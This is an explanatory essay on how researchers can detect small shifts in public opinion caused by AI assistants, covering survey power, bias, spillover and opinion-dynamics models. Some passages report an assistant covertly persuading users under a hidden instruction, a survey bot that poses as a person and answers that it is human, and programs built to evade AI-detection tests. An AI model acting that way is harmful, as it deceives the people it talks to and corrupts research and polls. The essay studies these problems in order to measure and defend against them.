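A pollster would need about 39,000 people in each of two simple random polls to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change. Two polls of 1,000 people each would usually detect a change only if it was more than 6 points. An analyst could pool 39 of these smaller polls from before a new model's release and compare them with 39 from after it, but collecting that many takes time, during which other events also move opinion.

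### Errors that more respondents don't cure

These figures assume that chance is the only source of error, but even large surveys can be biased. At the end of May 2021, a Carnegie Mellon University survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week put the share of American adults with at least one Covid-19 vaccine dose at 70%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The official figure was 53%. A Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people was 14 points too high, while an Ipsos online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited more carefully, came much closer.

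If chance were the only source of error, a sample of 250,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) that the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. A random sample of nine people has a standard error of about 17 points.

The team that ran the Facebook survey replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can sum up a survey's value for every purpose. They said their survey was as useful as a random sample of thousands or tens of thousands of people for deciding which areas should get resources. They have a point when the error is constant, because it then cancels out of any comparison. A poll that is always 5 points too high, for example, still measures change correctly. But the error in the vaccination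 surveys grew over the months, so they exaggerated both the level and the change.

Online panels may be especially unrepresentative in their use of AI. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, and found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. In Pew's survey five months earlier, only 44% of American adults used it at all. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because most of the Prolific sample was British, but a gap this large suggests that such panels contain too many heavy users. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups in an experiment fair, but a poll has no such protection.

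Changes in wording can also look like changes in belief. The eight-week study asked whether the government should provide a basic income that covers shelter, healthcare and food, whether it should pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, and whether every citizen should be guaranteed enough to live on. Somebody could easily support the guarantee but oppose the monthly payment because of its cost. A pollster who used one wording in January and another in June would measure the difference between the questions along with any change in opinion. If a question has to change, the pollster can randomly give half the sample the old wording and half the new to measure how much the wording matters.

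Some people answer polls to show loyalty to their party, like the Trump voters who picked the photograph of the emptier inauguration. Suppose newspapers report that an assistant favours one party's tax plan. Supporters of the other party might then protest by telling pollsters that they oppose the plan more strongly, even though they haven't changed their minds. Polling a million people instead of a thousand would not remove this false shift.

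When people drop out of a study, an assistant can appear to have changed opinions when it hasn't. Suppose a slanted assistant persuades no one, but 4% of its users, all opponents of the policy it promotes, are annoyed enough to leave before the final survey. If half the group supported the policy at the start, 52% of those who remain will support it. That false two-point shift is twice the size of the shift a pollster would need 39,000 people to detect. In the eight-week study, 81% of each group answered the final survey, and Velez and colleagues found no sign that the kinds of people who stayed differed between groups.

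### Surveys that AI fills in

A newer problem is that some respondents may not be people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, that completed surveys while posing as a person with a given age, income and party. It kept track of its earlier answers and typed with plausible mistakes. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials of questions designed to catch inattentive respondents. When instructed to type 17 if human or the first digits of pi if a language model, it always typed 17.

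Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. So few are needed because a one-point lead in a poll of that size is only 16 people. Polls that recruit by postal address are probably immune, since the pollster chooses whom to invite.

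Westwood's program could also usually infer a researcher's hypothesis, and he warns that such programs could produce data that confirm it. This would be a serious problem for persuasion experiments, where the hypothesis is usually easy to guess. A program posing as a participant might report being persuaded after a conversation with a persuasive chatbot.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he gave his program a survey to complete, which is much easier than getting it into a commercial panel and keeping it there. Platforms such as Prolific check identities and devices and watch how each account behaves over many surveys. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Other researchers have since tried to measure how many AI respondents there are:

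| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Respondents who failed at least one of five tests for AI | 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk; 2.4% of people tested in person |
| Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Automated programs among 5,200 respondents | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk; 1% or less on nine other platforms |
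| Sehgal and colleagues | Surveys and tasks in which a person got help from ChatGPT | 1% of 712,930 |

The first two studies disagree about Mechanical Turk partly because they counted different things. Zhang and colleagues' tests include typing patterns, so they can also catch a person who pastes in answers from a chatbot. Gordon and colleagues looked for programs working alone, and thought most of those they caught resembled old-fashioned bots. They also found that differences in the quality of human answers between platforms mattered several times more than AI did. Two of these researchers are Prolific employees, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, and Prolific is the kind of platform that performed best in their study. But Zhang and colleagues, none of whom lists an affiliation with Prolific, also found that its failure rate was statistically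 indistinguishable from that of people tested in person.

Zhang and colleagues invited experts to build programs that could evade their tests. Only one program was never caught, and the expert who built it had seen the tests. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so nobody would run it to make money. Someone who wanted to skew a poll might still accept that cost, since 52 fake answers would come to about $324. The main obstacle is getting 52 accounts accepted and then selected for the poll. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) argues that cost may also become less of a deterrent.

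Attempts to detect AI responses in surveys have had mixed results. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that software for detecting machine-written text does little better than chance against programs that play a consistent character, though clues in how respondents behave help somewhat. Xu and Malkin (2026) found in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that AI programs controlling a web browser often admitted to being AI and declined surveys meant for people.

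For most experiments, AI help at the rate Sehgal and colleagues found would hardly matter. They cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 SD, so help with 1% should shrink it by about 1%. The rate they found could be too low, because they saw only ChatGPT histories and most of the people who donated them also used other AI services.

Even a little AI help with survey answers could mislead studies of AI's influence on belief, though. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to use it on surveys, and over half of the responses with AI help involved attitudes, preferences or other personal judgements. Suppose 2% of heavy users let an assistant answer a question about rent control, and it always expresses support. If half of the other heavy users and half of non-users support the policy, support will appear to be 51% among heavy users and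 50% among non-users, although the assistant has changed nobody's mind. The false effect is in the same direction as the model's slant, so checking it against an archive of the model's answers would seem to confirm it.

Researchers can reduce this risk by interviewing people by phone or in person. Recruiting from a voter file, with a single-use code for each address as in the eight-week study, keeps out most fake accounts but doesn't stop a real voter from asking a chatbot what to answer.

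### Testing many topics

An unintended slant could affect any subject, so researchers looking for one have to ask about many. At the 5% level, a survey on 100 topics will produce about five statistically significant shifts even if the assistant has changed nothing. With 20 independent topics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

False positives remain a problem even when some of the effects are real. Suppose the assistant has shifted opinion on 10 of the 100 topics, and the study has 80% power for each. It will detect about eight of the real shifts and report four or five false ones, so more than a third of its findings will be wrong, and researchers won't be able to tell from the survey which ones.

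The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 topics, each would have to pass at the 0.05% level, which takes about 2.4 times as many people for the same power. Holm's method is a slightly less strict refinement. Researchers rank the results by p-value, the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no effect. They multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Velez and colleagues used Holm's method for nine questions about how people rated the covert assistant. The finding that users thought the assistant was trying to persuade them had an original p-value of about 0.0054. Multiplied by nine, that becomes 0.049, just under the 5% threshold.

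Testing fewer things is often better. If a model's archived answers lean one way on 40 of the 100 topics, researchers can write down the expected direction for each, average the 40 into one index, and run a single test. Averaging also reduces noise, because a slip on one question matters less. If the researchers have no prediction, they can search for shifts in one randomly chosen half of the sample and test only the promising ones in the other half. This reduces statistical power, but a false alarm in the first half is unlikely to appear again in the second.

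### Whether an undetectable shift can matter

If 269 of the roughly six million Floridians who voted in 2000 had switched from George W. Bush to Al Gore, Gore would have become president. A pollster would need nearly two billion people in each of two polls to detect a shift that small, which is less than 0.005% of the vote. Velez and colleagues consider the effect they found modest, but they write that effects of that size "could matter in a close election".

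The usual reply is that any small influence could decide such an election. A rainstorm or a badly timed remark could also have moved 269 votes, and nobody considers rain a threat to democracy. A company can't know beforehand which contest will be that close, and rival assistants might lean in opposite directions. Taking undetectable effects too seriously could also let the loser of any close election blame an assistant, and nobody could prove otherwise.

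Unlike rain, however, a widely used assistant might favour the same party everywhere. Suppose that margins in competitive contests are spread evenly between a 10-point win for one party and a 10-point win for the other, and that an assistant moves 0.1% of voters from one party to the other. Each margin changes by 0.2 points, which changes the winner in 1% of contests. In 500 contests, about five would have a different winner, all from the same party. A pollster would need nearly four million people in each of two polls to detect this 0.1% shift.

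A shift can matter even when it is too small for surveys of voters to detect, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors who regularly ask it the same questions could notice when its answers change. An audit can't show that anyone was persuaded, but a regulator may not need that proof, just as laws against bribing voters apply whether or not the bribes changed the result.

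## From effects on users to effects on a population

When a shift in public belief is too small for polls to detect, researchers can estimate it from the effect on users. They multiply four numbers: the share of adults who use the assistant, the share of those users who see the slanted content, the effect on the people who see it, and the fraction of that effect that lasts.

### One estimate from start to finish

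The following estimate is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose ChatGPT ran for eight weeks with the hidden instruction about a basic income that Velez and colleagues tested, then ran without it for a month. The estimate is of how much of the shift in American opinion would remain at the end of that month.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use ChatGPT | 44% | Pew's survey of February 2026 |
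| Users who hear the argument | 51% | The eight-week experiment |
| Effect on those who hear it | 0.068 SD | The eight-week experiment |
| Fraction left after a month | One half | Survey experiments, rounded |

0.44 × 0.51 × 0.068 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0076 SD

A pollster would need roughly 270,000 people in each of two polls to detect a change of about 0.2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

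The last input, the share of an effect that persists, is a compromise between two findings. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of an effect remained after a month. In an experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, Chen and colleagues measured an effect of 0.363 points on a five-point scale just after a chatbot conversation and 0.206 points, or 57% of the initial effect, five weeks later.

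A calculation like this can easily count exposure twice. The experiment's headline figure of 0.034 SD already includes people who never heard the argument, so it needs to be multiplied only by 0.44 and 0.5, which gives the same answer apart from rounding. Multiplying by 51% as well would wrongly halve the result.

The same mistake is easy to make with fading, because the experiment's figures already include some of it. Some participants had last heard the argument weeks before the final survey. The estimate is 0.015 SD while the instruction is in place, and the factor of one half applies only after the instruction is removed.

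Even so, the first two inputs are probably too high. Participants in the experiment were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, whereas Pew's 44% includes people who open ChatGPT once a month. In three survey waves in March and April 2026, Epoch AI found that 3.0 to 4.4% of American adults had used Claude in the past week, while 6% told Pew they use it at all. If the ratio of weekly users to all users is similar for ChatGPT, 22 to 32% of adults use it weekly.

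### Pushing everyone the same way

Another problem with the 0.034 SD estimate is that it counts movement in either direction as success, because the covert assistant argued against each participant's existing view, or took a side at random if the participant was neutral.

In a public split evenly between supporters and opponents, the effects of that treatment would mostly cancel out. Opponents moved 0.057 SD towards the policy and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it, so average support would rise by less than 0.02 SD. The main effect would be to bring the two groups slightly closer together.

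A company promoting a cause would argue for the same side with every user. The experiment can't show what effect that would have, because no supporter heard more arguments in favour. If supporters didn't move at all, promoting the policy to the same evenly split public would shift average opinion among users by 0.029 SD. If they moved as far as opponents did, the shift would be 0.057 SD. Arguing against the policy might achieve only 0.011 SD. Supporters might not move, because many are already near the top of the scale, but they also might, since Russian television in Ukraine had its effect on viewers who were already sympathetic. Their response would matter less in a referendum, because they would already be voting for the policy.

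### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the original estimate at a time.

| Change | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0076 SD |
| 6% of adults use the assistant, as with Claude | 0.0010 SD |
| Only the 13% of adults who get news from chatbots hear the argument | 0.0044 SD |
| Every user hears the argument | 0.015 SD |
| The effect is at the bottom of its 95% interval | 0 |
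| The effect is at the top of its 95% interval | 0.015 SD |
| The effect is as large as that of one open conversation | 0.040 SD |
| 36% of the effect is left after a month | 0.0055 SD |

Doubling any input doubles the estimate, but some inputs are much better known than others. Surveys give a fairly good idea of how many people use each assistant, and plausible figures for persistence differ by less than a factor of two. The effect on people who hear the argument could be anywhere from zero to twice the central estimate, allowing only for chance error, and it would be several times larger if the assistant argued openly. Measuring that effect and how many users encounter a slant more accurately would improve the estimate most.

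The average also hides large differences by age. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. With the other inputs unchanged, the shift would be about 0.011 SD in the younger group and 0.003 SD in the older group, which is more likely to vote.

Changing one input while holding the rest fixed can mislead when the inputs are related. Velez and colleagues note that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged, and that their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. Suppose half of users hear an argument 90% of the time and move by 0.02 SD when they do, while the other half hear it 10% of the time and move by 0.12 SD. Multiplying the average exposure (50%) by the average effect (0.07 SD) gives 0.035 SD. The actual average change across all users is 0.015 SD, because the argument mostly reaches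 the people it moves less.

### A campaign that has to buy attention

Chen and colleagues published a similar calculation in 2025 for a political campaign that has no assistant of its own and must persuade people to talk to one. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a persuasive bot. One version offered a dollar for taking part, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. In the team's survey experiment, support was about 5 percentage points higher a month after a conversation, so they estimated 57,000 extra votes.

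The researchers estimated that winning a vote costs between $48 and $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement, but they discounted only the video's effect. They counted the chatbot's full effect from their survey experiment but only 1% of the video's, reasoning that people pay less attention outside a survey. That 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts, whose median was 14%. At 14%, a vote by video would cost about $7. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

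Since those guesses were made, the eight-week experiment has found that, among people who heard the covert argument, its effect was about 19% of that of an open conversation. But the owner of a popular assistant doesn't need to buy attention, so the main obstacle in Chen and colleagues' calculation hardly applies.

### What multiplication leaves out

These calculations count only people who use the assistant. Someone whom the assistant persuades to support a basic income may argue for it with relatives who have never opened ChatGPT. An effect that reaches people through others is called spillover, and it can be larger than the direct effect. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that Rwandan hate radio drew more people into militia violence through spillover between neighbouring villages than through its direct effect in the villages that received it.

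The eight-week experiment couldn't detect spillover. Its 3,160 participants were scattered among millions of voters, which means few of them could have known each other, and nobody surveyed their friends and families.

In other experiments, spillover reaches the control group and can make the measured effect too small, as indirect exposure does when researchers compare users with non-users. The problem is worst when a company keeps 1% of its users on an old model, because nearly all of those users' friends who use the assistant have the new one.

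Spillover can also work against the original effect. A person who repeats an unusual claim to friends who know better may end up less convinced of it than before.

### Writing with an assistant's help

Some spillover reaches people through text that others wrote with an assistant. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about their political opinions. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then produced a version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. Writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

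Readers who didn't know which version they were reading rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when the paragraph was AI-assisted. Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme. But warning a new group that this could happen didn't make them edit more, and instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't reduce the effect. In a further study, readers were more persuaded by AI-assisted text when the AI had distorted it more.

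If AI makes left-wing writers seem further left and right-wing writers seem further right, the average opinion readers see may not change, though the public will look more divided than it is. To move the average, an assistant has to shift both groups' writing in the same direction. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested for such a shift by prompting nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the writer's meaning.

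The models pulled posts in consistent directions, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. A model's answers to direct questions did not always predict the direction. The models' answers about atheism were favourable, yet they weakened posts that supported it, so an audit based only on direct questions would have predicted the wrong direction on that topic.

### The network model

Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked what happens when people keep reading and answering one another's edited posts. They adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, in which every opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In each round, a person's opinion becomes

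new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read.

Here λ is stubbornness. Somebody with λ = 1 never changes, and somebody with λ = 0 simply adopts the average view of the people they follow. The AI edits each post before anyone reads it:

opinion in the edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν,

where ν is the position the AI pulls towards, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. In effect, everyone gains an invisible neighbour who always holds opinion ν.

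Take a population with an average opinion of 0.4 and an AI with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. A single round of editing raises the average opinion in the posts from 0.4 to 0.44, a one-off bias of 0.04. Readers move a little towards the edited posts and write new ones, which the AI edits again. The process levels off when people's attachment to their starting opinions balances the pull. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

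(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier when m = 0.9 | Final shift from a one-off bias of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The network therefore amplifies the bias only if people are fairly easy to sway. The multiplier exceeds 1 when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which can't happen if people give their starting opinion half the weight or more.

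The team also ran simulations on a real Twitter network with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections between them. The average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the largest ratio they report. This result depends partly on several assumptions. 60% of users passed every post through the same AI and always accepted its edits. Everyone kept adjusting to the people they followed for 100 rounds, with no outside news and no rival source pushing opinion the other way. Amplification was strongest when people were least stubborn.

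Experiments with people have supported the underlying model of social influence, but nobody has tested the version in which an AI edits what people write to each other. LinkedIn has since dropped its button for improving posts, which was a leading example of this kind of editing. The 8.9 multiplier shouldn't be applied to the estimate for ChatGPT, because an assistant that talks privately to its users doesn't rewrite what they later say to their friends. The model is useful for identifying what researchers would need to measure, namely how stubborn people are and how much of what they read an AI has edited.

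### Grok's explanations on X

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a button already in use on X that asks Grok to explain a post. Using X's published instructions, they had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and they repeated the test five times. Each explanation contained three claims. Another AI model then classified all 1,170 claims.

For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion rights, most of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. The team estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a post against abortion rights than one in favour, with an interval from 9 to 38 points.

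They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The lean came mainly from a guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and were all about abortion, so the result may not hold for X as a whole, and the team didn't measure whether the explanations changed anyone's mind. But the result shows that one sentence in the guidelines can tilt what readers of both kinds of post are told about abortion, even if that sentence never mentions it.

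### Simulated publics

Other researchers replace the equations with language models that simulate people. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) ran 50,000 simulated group discussions of controversial statements, with and without an assistant. After seven rounds, the assistant had changed a group's average rating by about 0.07 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale. It had the most influence when it disagreed with users and had access to their personal characteristics.

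These figures are averages of absolute differences, so rises and falls count the same. Chance differences between two runs would therefore give a figure above zero even if the assistant had no effect, and the 0.07 may be partly noise. Grisold and Schneider warn that simulated people can flatten real social identities, and they use their results to suggest hypotheses.

He, Shen and colleagues found much larger shifts in a simulation (*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, 2026). They added 80 AI advocates to an online discussion among 200 simulated people to argue against the majority view. The share opposed to capitalism rose by 33 percentage points and the share opposed to abortion by 12.5, while opposition to feminism barely moved. In the abortion discussion, 5 or 20 advocates had no detectable effect, but 40 did. Almost none of the shift remained when the researchers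 withdrew the 80 advocates after 10 rounds, but 5.5 points remained when they withdrew them after 30.

Few real discussions have two advocates for every five participants. The results also depend on which language model plays the people. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had six models simulate the same discussion of electric car subsidies. Opinions began with a spread of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to +1. After 20 rounds, the simulated people played by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly reached agreement, with a spread of 0.08, while those played by Claude Sonnet 5 were still divided, with a spread of 0.36. Some models changed their answers even without discussion. When they only answered the same survey repeatedly, the spread rose to 0.60 with GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5.

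Running a simulation on several models is a sensible check, but it can't correct an error they all share. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply. The models were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also agreed with one another considerably more than with the people they were imitating.

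A person on that forum may be persuaded and never say so, which would make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Still, a simulation of persuasion depends on simulated people changing their minds when real people would. If the models can barely predict this for a single reply, there is little reason to trust the size of a simulated shift after 50 rounds.

### Accumulation and decay

People use assistants for years, so the long-run effect of a slant depends on whether new exposure adds to the old faster than the old fades. Suppose each week of use moves a person's opinion by an amount a, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives to the following week. The total then rises towards a ceiling of

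a / (1 − r).

If 40% of an effect remains after four weeks, r is about 0.80 and the ceiling is about five weeks' worth of persuasion. With the slower fading that Chen and colleagues found, r is about 0.89 and the ceiling is about nine weeks' worth. Eight weeks of steady exposure would reach 84% of the first ceiling and 60% of the second, so years of use would produce an effect only 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as eight weeks of use.

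This is a reason to doubt that tiny effects must add up to large ones, but it assumes that persuasion keeps fading at a constant rate. In Velez and colleagues' social media test, the effect dropped quickly at first and then held fairly steady for several weeks. If part of each week's persuasion never fades, the total has no such ceiling and keeps growing until people's views can move no further. Participants in the basic income experiment were also exposed late, so they may have been further from any ceiling than these figures suggest.

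### Other forces in both directions

Random errors in an assistant's answers tend to cancel out over millions of conversations, but a consistent lean does not. Rival assistants reduce the effect of that lean only if they lean differently. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* found that 44% of adults said they use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI. If ChatGPT pushed its users one way and Gemini pushed its users equally hard the other way, the net shift would be less than half of what ChatGPT alone would cause. However, in Röttger and colleagues' study, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek never distorted writers in significantly opposite directions, and in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study, models from different companies had largely similar biases when they edited posts. On topics where assistants lean the same way, having several of them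 exposes more people to that lean.

Some users would leave an assistant that argued with them. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 covert conversations and generated new replies using the openly persuasive instruction. A model that predicts users' preferences rated these replies 0.41 SD lower than the covert ones. The prospect of losing customers might deter a company from trying to shift opinion, but if it went ahead and a tenth of users left, the population shift would fall by only about a tenth.

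Opposing messages from newspapers, parties and friends can also undo a shift in belief. These messages are most common on the subjects people care about most, while an obscure ballot measure gets few of them.

Multiplying the average effect per user by the number of users also ignores that some users have far more influence than others. Tsirtsis and colleagues raise the possibility that journalists or politicians will rely on a biased explanation of a subject. A reporter who copies one misleading sentence into an article with 200,000 readers exposes more people to it than thousands of users could by talking to friends. An official might act on a slanted summary even if public opinion doesn't change. Nobody has measured how often either happens, and a survey of the public would be a poor way to find out.

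### Randomising whole towns

To measure spillover, researchers can randomly assign whole towns instead of individuals. Users in some towns would get one version of the assistant, and users in the other towns would get another. The researchers would then survey both users and non-users. If non-users' beliefs differ between the two groups of towns by more than chance would explain, the assistant's influence must have reached them through other people or local media.

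In an invented example, support for a policy is 3 points higher among users in the towns with the slanted version than among users in the other towns, and 1 point higher among non-users. If 44% of adults use the assistant, opinion in those towns has shifted by 0.44 × 3 + 0.56 × 1, or about 1.9 points. Multiplying the effect on users by their share of the population would give only 1.3. The researchers could also keep a random half of users in some of those towns on the ordinary version, to learn how much of the 3 points came from the assistant itself and how much from other users.

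The drawback is cost. People in the same town tend to resemble one another, so a second respondent from a town adds less information than a respondent from somewhere new. With k respondents per town, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between towns. If ρ is 0.02 and the researchers survey 200 people in each town, they need about five times as many people as an ordinary experiment does. To detect a shift of 0.015 SD, the estimate for ChatGPT while the instruction is running, they would need some 350,000 people in about 1,750 towns for each version. Surveying more people per town wouldn't help much, because even with unlimited respondents they would need about 1,400 towns. Asking the same people beforehand could cut these numbers considerably, perhaps to a fifth if earlier answers predicted later ones as well as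 they did in the eight-week experiment.

Friendships also cross town boundaries, especially online, so some spillover would still reach the comparison towns. Researchers working with a social network could instead randomise clusters of users who mostly talk to one another. Either way, they would need the company's help and would be experimenting on people who never agreed to use the assistant.

A cheaper design still assigns individuals at random but also measures the effect on their friends. At the start, each participant names a few people they often talk to, and the researchers later survey those people too. Because participants are randomly assigned to the slanted version, their friends' indirect exposure to it is also random, so the two groups of friends can be compared fairly. The eight-week experiment could barely detect the effect on participants, and the effect on their friends would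 probably be smaller.
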